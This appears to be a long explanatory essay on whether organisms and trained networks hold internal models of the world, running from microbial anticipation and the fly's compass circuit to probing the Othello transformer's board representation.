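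Experimenters can avoid guessing about a microbe's natural history by choosing the sequence of events themselves. In *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales*, López García de Lomana, Kaur and colleagues (2017) repeatedly exposed yeast to caffeine, a neutral cue, and then to a toxin. They also selected against mutants that resisted the toxin all the time. According to the Institute for Systems Biology's *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future*, the yeast evolved a link between the cue and the toxin response in as few as 50 generations. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* reports a similar result in bacteria after about 850 generations of alternating between a sugar and a herbicide.

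### A slime mould and a missed pulse

All these links took generations to form, but the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can pick up a rhythm within hours. It is a single giant cell that crawls about a centimetre an hour. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let pieces of it crawl along a narrow lane in warm, humid air. They made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, three times at regular intervals, and the slime mould slowed down each time. They then kept the air warm and humid.

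With pulses an hour apart, 60% of the slime moulds slowed down again at the time of at least one missed pulse. Half of these did so once, a third twice and the rest three times. A slowdown counted only if the lowest speed fell at the time of the missed pulse, not slightly before or after it. Every interval from 30 to 90 minutes produced this effect in some slime moulds. Such rhythms are rare in nature, so the slime moulds are unlikely to have inherited a rhythm matched to these particular intervals.

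After the slowing had stopped, a single new pulse brought it back an hour later in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on when the pulse came. This resembles recall, but Saigusa and colleagues leave open whether the slime mould can recall anything, because the slowing returned only with the one-hour interval and not with 40 or 80 minutes.

Their explanation needs only a large collection of chemical oscillators with many different periods. Each has a phase θ, which runs from 0 to 1 and then starts again:

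dθ/dt = ω + εH(t) sin(2πθ) + noise

Here ω is the oscillator's natural frequency, ε is the strength of the stimulus, and H is 1 during a dry pulse and 0 otherwise. An oscillator contributes most to movement at θ = 0 and least at θ = 0.5, and a dry pulse pushes it towards 0.5. An oscillator with a period of 60 minutes returns to its low point just as the next hourly pulse arrives, so the pulses reinforce one another. One with a period of 45 minutes goes through one and a third cycles between pulses, so it is out of step with them. An hour after the third pulse, many of the 60-minute oscillators reach their low point together, and the slime mould slows down. The slowing fades as oscillators with slightly different periods drift apart.

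Similarly, if you hold down a piano's sustain pedal and sing a note into the strings, the ones tuned to that note keep sounding after you stop. They carry information about the note, but nothing in the piano uses it. In the slime mould, the oscillators appear to control movement, so the stored rhythm does affect behaviour. Evidence of a benefit is missing, because Saigusa and colleagues did not test whether slowing at the right time protects the cell. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and Morawski, 2026) has since reported that anticipation also affects movement in a different amoeba.

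### The clock in cyanobacteria

The clearest decouplable model in a microbe is probably the circadian clock of cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria. The clock is a set of proteins whose chemical state cycles about every 24 hours, which lets the cell prepare for dawn and dusk. For example, some species start making nitrogen-fixing enzymes just before dark, because oxygen from photosynthesis interferes with those enzymes.

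Mendaña, Santos-Merino and colleagues (2025), in *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria*, kept cells on a cycle of light and dark for three days and then left the light on. They tracked a gene whose activity normally peaks at dusk. In individual cells, that activity kept rising and falling over the next three days with a period of 23.8 hours, though the constant light gave no cue to the time of day.

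Growth competitions test whether a cell that has a clock also uses it. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* (Jabbur, Dani and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers mixed strains with clock periods of 23, 25 and 30 hours and grew them in artificial days of 22 or 30 hours. In each case the strain whose period best matched the day won, even when it was a mutant competing with the normal strain.

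This comes close to a direct test of whether the microbe uses its clock. If so, a mutation that slows the clock should hurt the microbe in short days and help it in long ones, and this is what happens. General ill health cannot explain the result, because it would hurt the mutant in both.

Experiments with strains that lack a working clock support the same conclusion. Vanderbilt University's *Testing the fitness of biological clocks* (2004) reports that normal cells grew much faster than clockless ones in the same flask under a 24-hour cycle. *Spectres of Clock Evolution* reports that this advantage disappeared in constant light. The benefit therefore seems to come from matching the outside world rather than from keeping the cell's own processes in order.

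Jabbur and colleagues call the clock "an internal estimate of external time". This description fits the cell's clock better than it would fit the rock on the beach, because light resets the clock when it is wrong. The clock also controls much of what the cell does. In the strain that Mendaña and colleagues studied, 64% of genes follow the daily rhythm.

They also grew this strain in constant light for 1,248 generations, at high temperature and with extra carbon dioxide. The evolved cells grew about six times as fast as their ancestors and had lost the daily rhythm in their gene activity. The mutation responsible shortened a protein that passes the clock's signal to the genes, so the clock itself may still have been running, disconnected from the genes. The mutant's genes were also stuck in the pattern that normal cells show in bright light, which could account for much of the faster growth,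 and the ancestor grew faster at ordinary levels of carbon dioxide. The experiment therefore does not establish that natural selection discards a model of day and night once there are no nights.

### What a single cell can learn

Evolution set the approximate period of the circadian clock, and light during the cell's own life sets its time. In *E. coli*, evolution alone produced the link between lactose and maltose. As Zimmer points out, the bacterium does not learn the association as Pavlov's dogs learned theirs. A cell that is exposed to lactose a hundred times without maltose will still prepare for maltose, and only mutation and selection can remove the link.

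Single cells do change with experience in simpler ways. In *The cognitive cell*, Lyon (2015) counts habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, among the abilities of bacteria. She also describes an experiment in which researchers deprived *E. coli* of phosphate for 45 minutes, gave it plenty for an hour and then deprived it again. The bacteria started making a phosphate-scavenging enzyme sooner than cells that had not been through the first shortage. The first shortage had made them produce more of the proteins that detect shortages, and some of these proteins were probably left over. This is a form of memory, but it counts as a forecast only if one shortage makes another more likely.

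The single-celled pond organism *Stentor roeseli* can switch to a different response when one fails, rather than only strengthening or weakening the same one. Over a century ago, Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that if something irritates it repeatedly, it tries a series of increasingly vigorous ways to avoid the irritation, and finally lets go of its anchor and swims away. A later attempt to reproduce this failed, but Gunawardena (2022), in *Learning Outside the Brain*, argues that the attempt was badly flawed and reports that his own decade-long project confirmed Jennings's account.

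Associative learning would be closer to anticipation. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) exposed *Amoeba proteus* to an electric field together with a peptide that attracts it. The amoebae then moved in a new pattern for 44 minutes on average, which the researchers interpret as conditioned behaviour.

Gunawardena explains why pairing two stimuli isn't enough to show that an organism has learned to predict one from the other. In animals, conditioning fails if food comes as often without the bell as with it. It also fails for a light that always accompanies a bell if the bell already predicts the food. The psychologists Rescorla and Wagner proposed a rule that explains the second result:

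new V = old V + η(λ − total V of all the cues present)

V is how strongly a cue predicts food, λ is the value for food that arrives, and η is the learning rate. If λ is 1 and the bell's V has already reached 1, the total is 1, the error in brackets is 0, and the light's V stays at 0. Learning therefore depends on errors in prediction, not just on events happening close together in time. Researchers could run both tests on amoebae. If presenting the field and the peptide at random times relative to each other changed the amoebae's movement as much as pairing them did, researchers would have no reason to say that the cells had learned to predict anything.

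### A reflex with a useful delay

A sceptic can accept all the experiments on *E. coli* and still deny that the cell has a model, or that any part of it represents future oxygen or maltose. On this view, warming turns some genes off, lactose turns others on, and natural selection has kept these reflexes because their effects come at a useful time.

In simulations by Tagkopoulos and colleagues, cells needed little machinery to anticipate food. The cells evolved in a world where food arrived shortly after either of two signals appeared alone, but not after both appeared together. In the best network, only 11 of 31 links were essential. A signal triggers production of a protein that starts the manufacture of the food-harvesting protein but blocks the last step. When the signal ends, the blocking protein quickly breaks down, and the harvesting protein appears just as the food does. Tagkopoulos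 and colleagues call this an internal representation of the environment, but one could also call it a delayed reflex.

The usual reply is correct that an explanation of the delay is incomplete if it omits the regularity, since the delay has the right length only because food used to arrive at that time. But an explanation of a key's shape is also incomplete if it omits the lock. This history explains why the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show that the mechanism represents anything.

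A better test is whether a single internal variable keeps changing on its own, is corrected by sensory input and guides many different responses. The cyanobacterial clock meets all three criteria. So far, the way *E. coli* prepares for low oxygen when warmed and for maltose when it detects lactose looks more like a reflex. An experimenter could challenge that conclusion by warming *E. coli* while adding other signals that it is not in a gut. If the cell combines evidence about where it is, its low-oxygen response should weaken, whereas a reflex would stay the same unless the added signals happened to act on the same genes.

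In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) work within the free-energy principle and accept that even single cells embody a model of their environment. But they set a higher standard for cognition. They argue that it requires the ability to detach from the present and model counterfactual possibilities, such as the results of actions the organism has not taken, so flexible behaviour alone does not qualify.

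Lyon prefers a broader definition of cognition, under which bacteria qualify. She points out that biologists study respiration wherever they find it, whereas they judge cognition against the human case. This is a fair complaint about how the word is used, but the stricter criterion still identifies an ability that makes a practical difference. When the order of events changes, a population of bacteria with a fixed link has to wait for the right mutations. An organism that could compare possible actions before trying any of them might cope the first time.

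The cyanobacterial clock doesn't meet this standard. It lets the cell prepare for daily changes before sensing them, but it repeats the same cycle whatever the cell might do. To model alternatives, the cell would need to predict the results of each of at least two possible actions and choose between them based on those predictions.

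## Internal models in animal brains

Rats seem able to choose between actions based on what each would lead to, which the cyanobacterial clock cannot do. Psychologists first argued for this from behaviour alone. Neuroscientists later recorded from cells that might hold the rat's model, and more recently they have changed the activity of such cells to see what the animal does. The most complete case so far comes from the fruit fly.

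### Learning without reward

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze of 14 junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day and steadily made fewer wrong turns. A second group never found any and improved only a little. A third group found food for the first time on day 11, and on day 12 it made about as few errors as the group that had always found food. Tolman concluded that these rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food, and called this latent learning.

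The rival theory was that rewards strengthen links between a stimulus and a response. Its defenders could explain the result without a map. They could say that leaving the maze was itself a mild reward, so the rats had been forming the right habits all along, and food on day 11 only gave them a reason to hurry.

Detours are harder to explain. Tolman and Honzik also built a maze with three routes to the food, in which the two shorter routes shared a final stretch, and then blocked that stretch. Rats that ran into the block on the shortest route mostly backed out and took the longest, skipping the middle one. In a more famous experiment in 1946, Tolman and two colleagues blocked a roundabout route and opened 18 new paths that fanned out from the same point. The most popular path, chosen by 36% of the rats, led almost straight to where the food had been. But a lamp hung near the food, so the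 rats may have headed for the light.

Tolman's 1948 article *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* made such results famous, and philosophers and psychologists usually cite it as an early case for inner representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading badly distorts the text by projecting later psychology onto it. Whatever Tolman meant, the behaviour alone fit both readings.

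Reward devaluation is a cleaner test. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods. When the lever was returned, pressing it no longer delivered food. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they had earned pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference.

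To see why this matters, consider a rat that stores only a value Q for pressing, and updates it after each press:

new Q = old Q + η(r − old Q)

Here r is the reward that followed the press, and the rule has the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's for a single cue. If one press in five earns a pellet worth 1, Q settles around 0.2. The rat never presses while it is learning to dislike the pellets, so Q stays at 0.2 and the rat should press as much as before. A rat that knows what pressing produces can instead calculate the value when it needs it:

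Q(press) = P(pellet | press) × value of a pellet

If the pellet's value drops to −1, this immediately gives −0.2. The lever has to deliver nothing during the test, because even one disgusting pellet would start to lower the stored value through ordinary learning.

Adams found in 1982 that the effect disappeared in rats that had earned 500 pellets instead of 100. These rats kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted. Both groups had pressed the lever during training, so an observer who watched only the training could not have told which group was using a model.

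The model in this experiment is also tiny, since it needs only one link between an action and its result. And there is a way to pass without a map even in a maze. A learner can store, for each position s, how often it expects to visit every other position s′ from there, with later visits counting for less. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the successor representation, M, and it gives the value of a position as:

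V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward at s′. If the reward changes, so does V, with no retraining. But M summarises the old routes. Suppose it links the short, middle and long routes to the food with strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. When the rat hits the block on the short route, the first number falls. The second stays at 0.8 until the rat tries the middle route, so that is where this learner goes next.

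| What the animal stores | The food becomes disgusting | The shared stretch is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Values of actions | Keeps pressing | Tries the middle route |
| Successor representation | Presses less | Tries the middle route |
| Map of the maze | Presses less | Takes the long route |

Tolman and Honzik's rats behaved as the last row of the table describes. People may use a mixture of the methods in the table. Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2017 that their volunteers adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, as expected if they relied partly on a successor representation.

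### Cells that stand for places

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in one particular part of its enclosure. In 2005 the laboratory of Edvard and May-Britt Moser reported grid cells in a neighbouring region. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Both types can keep their firing patterns after the lights go out, presumably because the brain adds up the animal's own movements. This is some evidence of decouplability, though a rat in the dark can still smell and touch its surroundings.

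Replay is better evidence. When a rat pauses, its place cells often fire in a rapid sequence that traces, in a fraction of a second, a path the rat would take several seconds to run. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster studied this in 2013 in an arena two metres square with 36 food wells. One well was "home" for the day, and the rat had to return to it after each search for food elsewhere. Just before the rat set off for home, the sequences tended to run from where it stood to the home well, and they predicted the path it took. This happened even when the combination of start and goal was new to the rat. The cells stood for places the rat was not in, much as Gładziejewski's imaginary car could try out grooves on a miniature track.

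It isn't settled whether rats use these sequences to plan. In 2021 Gillespie and colleagues recorded replay in a maze with many arms and found that it mostly represented places where the rat had found food or places it had not visited for a while. It did not predict which arm the rat would choose next. Replay may mainly preserve memories, in which case it is decoupled from the present but is not a rehearsal of possible actions.

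### The fly's compass

The fruit fly has a simpler model with only one variable, and researchers can watch nearly all of it at once. Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), fixed a fly's head under a microscope and let the fly walk on a floating ball inside a cylindrical screen. The picture on the screen turned when the fly turned. They recorded a set of neurons, now usually called EPG neurons, whose branches divide a ring-shaped part of the brain into wedges. A single bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, like the needle of a compass.

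Seelig and Jayaraman tested whether the bump was a picture of the bright stripe on the screen by showing the fly a complicated scene. If it was, the pattern should have become wider or more complicated, but there was still one bump of about the same width. Two identical stripes also produced only one bump. The bump's angle relative to the scene differed between flies, so it is not a fixed map of the visual field either.

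In complete darkness, the bump continued to follow the fly's turns, though it drifted from the true direction over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump kept its place, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. Even when the activity had nearly faded, it reappeared in the expected wedge as soon as the fly moved. If the landmark suddenly jumped, the bump usually followed it. A filter behaves this way, updating its estimate from the animal's own movements and correcting it with landmarks.

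Theorists had proposed a circuit of this kind decades earlier, to explain cells in mammals that fire when the head points in a certain direction. In a ring attractor, each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits the rest, so one bump of activity can sustain itself anywhere on the ring. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identifies a second set of neurons that move the bump around the ring when the fly turns. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested the theory with optogenetics, which uses a laser to switch on neurons that have been given a light-sensitive protein. They created a second bump where they chose, and the original one died away. When they turned the laser off, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted to nearby positions. The EPG neurons are therefore part of the circuit that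 stores the direction, and do not just display a value stored elsewhere.

### Moving the needle

None of this shows that the fly steers by its compass. Kim and colleagues' artificial bump had no significant effect on behaviour. But they tested flies flying in the dark, where the bump had mostly stopped following the flies' turns, and there is no sign that the flies were trying to hold a course.

Flies that are holding a course do respond when their compass is shifted. A walking fly will often keep a bright bar at one arbitrary angle for many minutes, as if the bar were the sun. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* reports that when Jonathan Green and colleagues rotated the compass of such flies by stimulating EPG neurons, the flies slowed down and turned, and they turned further if the compass had rotated further. Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues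 (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, moved the bump chemically, through the neurons that normally signal turns. The flies typically turned in the direction that would bring the bump back by the shortest way, and it returned to its starting point in 40% of trials. The flies corrected their course in the direction the false reading implied, which is the kind of effect a test of use requires.

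To correct an error, the fly also needs a goal to compare its heading with. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found a likely candidate for this goal signal in another set of neurons, FC2, which have their own movable bump. When they shifted the bar by 90° while the fly was holding a course, the EPG bump moved by about 90° and the FC2 bump stayed where it was. They analysed only trials in which the fly later returned to its old course, because in those trials its goal had presumably not changed.

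The stronger evidence came from stimulating the FC2 neurons at two places about half the structure's width apart. If the bump's position represents the goal, the fly should switch between two headings about 180° apart. The flies' average headings for the two places differed by 166°. A third set of neurons, PFL3, receives both signals and sends a command to turn left or right. Flies were worse at holding arbitrary courses when Mussells Pires and colleagues disrupted the output of some of these cells.

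These experiments partly solve a problem with the bacterium that makes a digestive enzyme, where a different belief combined with a different goal would fit the same behaviour. In the fly, researchers can change the estimate and the goal separately and predict a different result for each. Individual flies also kept to one goal angle over days to weeks in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (Weisman, Mohren and colleagues, 2025), which held them in virtual reality for at least two weeks and fed them drops of sugar.

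Experiments on the hippocampus provide less specific evidence. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues trained rats to visit the two outer arms of a W-shaped track in turn, returning to the centre each time. They used electrical pulses to interrupt the brief bursts of activity in which replay occurs. The rats became worse at choosing the next outer arm, which required remembering the last one, but not at returning to the centre. Rats that received the pulses slightly later did not show this impairment. So something in those bursts matters for memory, but because the pulses disrupt everything in the bursts, the experiment cannot show that their content was a path.

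In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues did change the content. Their mice ran along a virtual corridor and licked for a reward at one location. When the researchers stimulated a few of the place cells that normally fire at that location, the mice became more likely to lick elsewhere, as though they had already arrived.

### The governor and the outfielder

Some philosophers doubt that even a variable which steers behaviour has to be a representation. In 1995 Tim van Gelder made the case with James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. The angle of the arms, θ, obeys:

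d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the speed of the engine, n the gearing, l the length of the arms, g gravity and r friction. Watt's governor controls the speed without measuring it, comparing it with a target or calculating a correction, though an engineer could have built a device that took those steps. Van Gelder argued that the arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and that it is a mistake to describe the angle of the arms as representing the speed. He thought cognition might work the same way.

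William Bechtel replied that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed, because the valve uses it as a stand-in. The usual tests partly support him. The angle tracks the speed, and lifting the arms by hand closes the valve as though the engine were running too fast. But if the spindle comes loose from the engine, the arms soon drop and carry no information about the speed. The fly's bump, however, keeps its place in the dark and moves correctly when the fly turns. Tracking and use don't distinguish the two, so anyone who thinks the fly has a model and the governor does not is relying on decouplability.

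A baseball outfielder seems a better candidate for a model, since catching a high ball looks like predicting where it will land. Seville Chapman showed in 1968 that prediction is unnecessary. Ignoring air resistance, suppose the ball will land at time T and moves horizontally at speed v. At time t its height is ½gt(T − t), and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For a fielder standing at the landing point and looking up at an angle α:

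tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt / 2v

So tan α rises at a constant rate. If the rate increases, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it decreases, the ball will land in front. The fielder only has to run in a way that keeps the rate constant. In 2009 Philip Fink and colleagues asked experienced players to chase virtual balls that changed course in mid-flight, and the players' running fitted this rule better than it fitted a prediction of the landing point. The rule works only while the fielder can see the ball, so a fielder who looks away, runs to a spot and then looks up must be using something else.

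### How dragonflies catch their prey

Many animals that intercept prey could use a similar rule, called proportional navigation. The chaser turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to the target is rotating. With a factor of 3, for example, it turns 6° to the left when the target's direction swings 2° to the left. Once the direction stops changing, the two are on a collision course and the chaser can stop turning. *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* accounts for both species' attacks this way. Biologists long assumed that dragonflies did much the same.

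Matteo Mischiati, Huai-Ti Lin and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2015, in *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering*. They attached reflective markers to the heads and bodies of dragonflies and filmed them hunting fruit flies or a bead that the researchers moved with a pulley. If a dragonfly only reacts to its prey, it should stop turning once it is on course for prey that flies straight. But the dragonflies made large turns even then, according to HHMI, the institute that ran the study. The turns lined the dragonfly up with the prey's path so that it could seize the prey from below.

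Those turns created a second problem for a dragonfly that only reacted to what it saw, because rotating its body should make the prey's image slide across its eyes. An earlier conference abstract, *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*, gives the drift as about 13° relative to the body but only 5° relative to the head, because the head turns to compensate. A dragonfly's head takes about 25 milliseconds to react to a slipping image, but these compensating movements came only about 4 milliseconds after the body's, too soon for vision to have caused them. Mischiati and colleagues concluded that the dragonfly predicts how its own steering will shift the image and moves its head to match. When the prey swerved unexpectedly, the dragonfly took about 50 milliseconds to respond, which is consistent with a visual reaction.

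The first argument rules out only one reactive rule. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a review, notes that the flight paths fit several guidance strategies about equally well, and that dragonflies seem to align themselves with the prey's direction of flight and keep the prey within a cone overhead. A dragonfly that reacted to both the prey's position and its direction of flight would also turn while the prey flew straight. *Strategies of dragonfly interception* (Chance, 2019) suggests that dragonflies might instead combine heading straight for the prey with holding a constant angle to it.

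The timing of the head movements is much better evidence, because no rule that relies on vision can respond sooner than the visual system's delay allows. The remaining alternative explanation is mechanical, since a loosely mounted head tends to stay put when the body turns beneath it. An experimenter could test this by giving the dragonfly's body an unexpected push. Inertia would steady the head as well as it does in a planned turn, but a prediction based on the dragonfly's own steering commands would not help until some sense had detected the push.

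There is also evidence that dragonflies predict their prey's movement. Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017) recorded neurons that become more sensitive just ahead of a small moving target (*A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*). If the target briefly disappears, the sensitive region spreads forward along the target's expected path.

*Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* analyses chases in which human pursuers sometimes changed direction before they could have seen their opponent turn, and sometimes when the opponent did not turn at all. These mistaken turns are evidence that the pursuers were predicting, because a pursuer who only reacted to the opponent's turns would not make them.

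### A test on a system with known answers

Neuroscientists rarely know in advance how the system they are studying works, so they cannot easily check their methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried several standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand the chip completely, and a simulation let the researchers observe the state of all 3,510 transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

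First they removed one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases this had no effect, and in 1,560 none of the games would start. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game, but they do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, as neurons in the visual system might, though none of the five examples shown had any direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical method for finding which parts of the chip influence each other identified some connections correctly, but in one game it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other registers. Reducing the activity of the whole chip to six underlying signals recovered its clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.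 Even so, someone who knew only these results would have little idea how a processor works.

This is a serious warning about recordings and lesions. It applies less to the experiments on the fly's compass, because Jonas and Kording never set an internal signal to a chosen value and checked whether the chip behaved as predicted. They accept that someone who already had the right hypothesis about the chip's structure could test it fairly easily. Fly researchers had the theory of ring attractors before they found the ring. The warning applies more strongly to the hippocampus, which handles many more variables at once.

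### Learning what the eyes cannot see

Researchers have recently studied how brains come to represent states that look identical but call for different actions. Weinan Sun, Johan Winnubst and colleagues published the most detailed study, *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, in 2025. They followed thousands of hippocampal neurons while mice learned to run along two nearly identical virtual tracks. A cue near the start showed whether the reward would be at the nearer or the farther of two places, and after the cue the mouse passed through stretches that looked the same on both tracks.

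At first, activity in these matching stretches was similar on both tracks. It gradually diverged as the mice got better at the task, until separate groups of cells represented "here, with the reward near" and "here, with the reward far". Several standard types of artificial neural network did not naturally reproduce this course of learning. The clone-structured causal graph, a model that did reproduce it, keeps several copies of each visible scene and learns from the sequence of events which copy it is in. These results support the idea that the hippocampus infers hidden states, although a different learning rule might produce the same changes.

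In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory studied a hidden state with only two values. Mice reported whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. The pattern was on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and 20% of the time in others, and the mice got no signal when the odds changed. They learned the current odds and used them, doing better than chance even when the pattern was invisible. Researchers could read the mice's estimate of the odds from at least 20% to 30% of the brain regions they examined, including early visual areas and areas that control movement.

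But the mice did not infer the odds optimally. A running average of their own recent choices explained their behaviour better than exact Bayesian inference did. Like the bacterium's counter, such an average can largely substitute for a posterior.

Even an insect can remember the direction of something it no longer senses. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) describes flies that follow the edge of an odour plume, repeatedly leaving the plume and coming back. Outside the plume they can't smell where the edge is, and they appear to return by remembering its direction. Their compass bump stayed aligned with their heading throughout and did not change with the odour, so the memory of the edge is probably stored elsewhere.

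Researchers have begun to add perturbation experiments to this evidence. In 2024 Karyna Mishchanchuk and colleagues reported that mice need the ventral (lower) hippocampus to infer which of two options is currently better in a task where this changes without warning. This result has the same limits as other lesion-style results. A sharper test would use Sun and colleagues' two tracks. An experimenter would wait until a mouse that had seen the "near" cue reached a stretch common to both tracks, then activate the cells that represent that stretch when the reward is far away. If those cells carry the hidden state, the mouse should run past the nearer reward location and lick at the farther one.

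## Reading a model out of a trained network

Artificial networks allow much cleaner experiments than brains do. To change what a mouse's hippocampus represents, an experimenter has to find the right cells among thousands and stimulate them through the skull. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can record every activation, set any of them to a chosen value and run the same input again. With this access, the main difficulty is deciding which pattern of activations would count as a model.

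### A simple map to a simplified world

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes the clearest proposal so far. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The world W is the living room, the input X is the camera image, Z is the activations in some middle layer, and the output Y goes to the motors. M is a simplified world, here the robot's position on a floor plan.

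```
image X  ── f₁ ──>  activations Z  ── f₂ ──>  output Y
   ^                      |
   α                      g
   |                      v
world W  ── φ ──>   floor plan M
```

There are two routes from the living room to the floor plan. Someone with a tape measure can find the position directly, which is the function φ. The other route takes a picture (α), runs it through the first part of the network (f₁) and reads the position off the activations with a probe (g). The network contains the model if both routes give the same answer, or nearly the same:

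g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), for every state w of the world

Mathematicians say such a diagram commutes. Both φ and g must be simple, by a standard the researcher sets in advance. Often g must be linear and φ must be something a person could label. If g could be any function, it could do the computation itself, much as a lookup table let a device that only recorded two earthquake sensors pass Wentworth's test.

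Simplicity does not exclude every trivial case, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain the relation between countries and their capitals in roughly linear form, so finding capitals in the activations of a network that receives those counts does not show that it learned anything. By Takens's theorem, if a system of n variables follows a smooth deterministic rule, 2n + 1 successive readings of just one quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the whole state. A network that receives seven such readings from a three-variable system therefore usually has the full state in its input, though perhaps in a warped form.

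A model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. In a network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews, a model of sentiment is not emergent, because the task requires the network to represent sentiment. A model is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in a predictable way. A robot's representation of its position on a floor plan would be causal if shifting that position made the robot steer as though it stood somewhere else. A model is *local* if it meets these conditions only in some situations. One language model, tuned on descriptions of actions in a small invented domain, kept track of the state of that domain, but nobody showed that this explained how it handled other text.

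For example, in 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation alone predicted very accurately whether a review was positive.

| Part of the scheme | In the review network |
|---|---|
| World, W | Customers and their feelings about products |
| Input, X | The text of a review so far |
| Activations, Z | The values of all the neurons |
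| Output, Y | The next character |
| Simplified world, M | Whether the writer is pleased |
| Direct route, φ | A human reader's label |
| Probe, g | The value of one neuron |

The network's model of the writer's mood is learned, because no single character of the text reveals that mood. It is emergent, because the next character, which the network was trained to predict, does not reveal it either. It is also causal, because holding the neuron at one value made the network write positive reviews and holding it at another made it write negative ones. The model is far from complete, since mood alone does not determine the next character.

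This definition requires less than the tests for animals. It covers only the present state of the world, and Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions for later. It does not require the representation to persist without input. Performance is also irrelevant, so a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses from a lookup table has no model of the game.

### The Othello network

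Most of the debate about models in trained networks has centred on one small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on the moves made around it since it was placed.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, written as 60 arbitrary symbols, and was not given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check whether it had memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without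 any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games.

They then tried to read the board from the activations. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was wrong on at least 20% of squares, hardly better than the same probe on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

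*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which the earlier probe had tested for. A linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" was right on up to 99.6% of squares, while one for black and white stayed at about 75%. This is the exclusive-or problem again. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move, and no linear function can compute that combination. The nonlinear probe could, so it had done part of the computation itself.

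The linear result has held up against stricter baselines. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, the score that simple facts about the input already allow, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the floor is 0.80, the accuracy reached by using the record of who placed each disc and ignoring later changes of colour. The ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board. A linear probe for black and white scores 0.74, which is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30 of the range from floor to ceiling, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks the changes of colour. The "mine or yours" probe scores 0.99 and recovers 92% of the range above its own floor. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other networks by training seven language models on Othello and recovering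 the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

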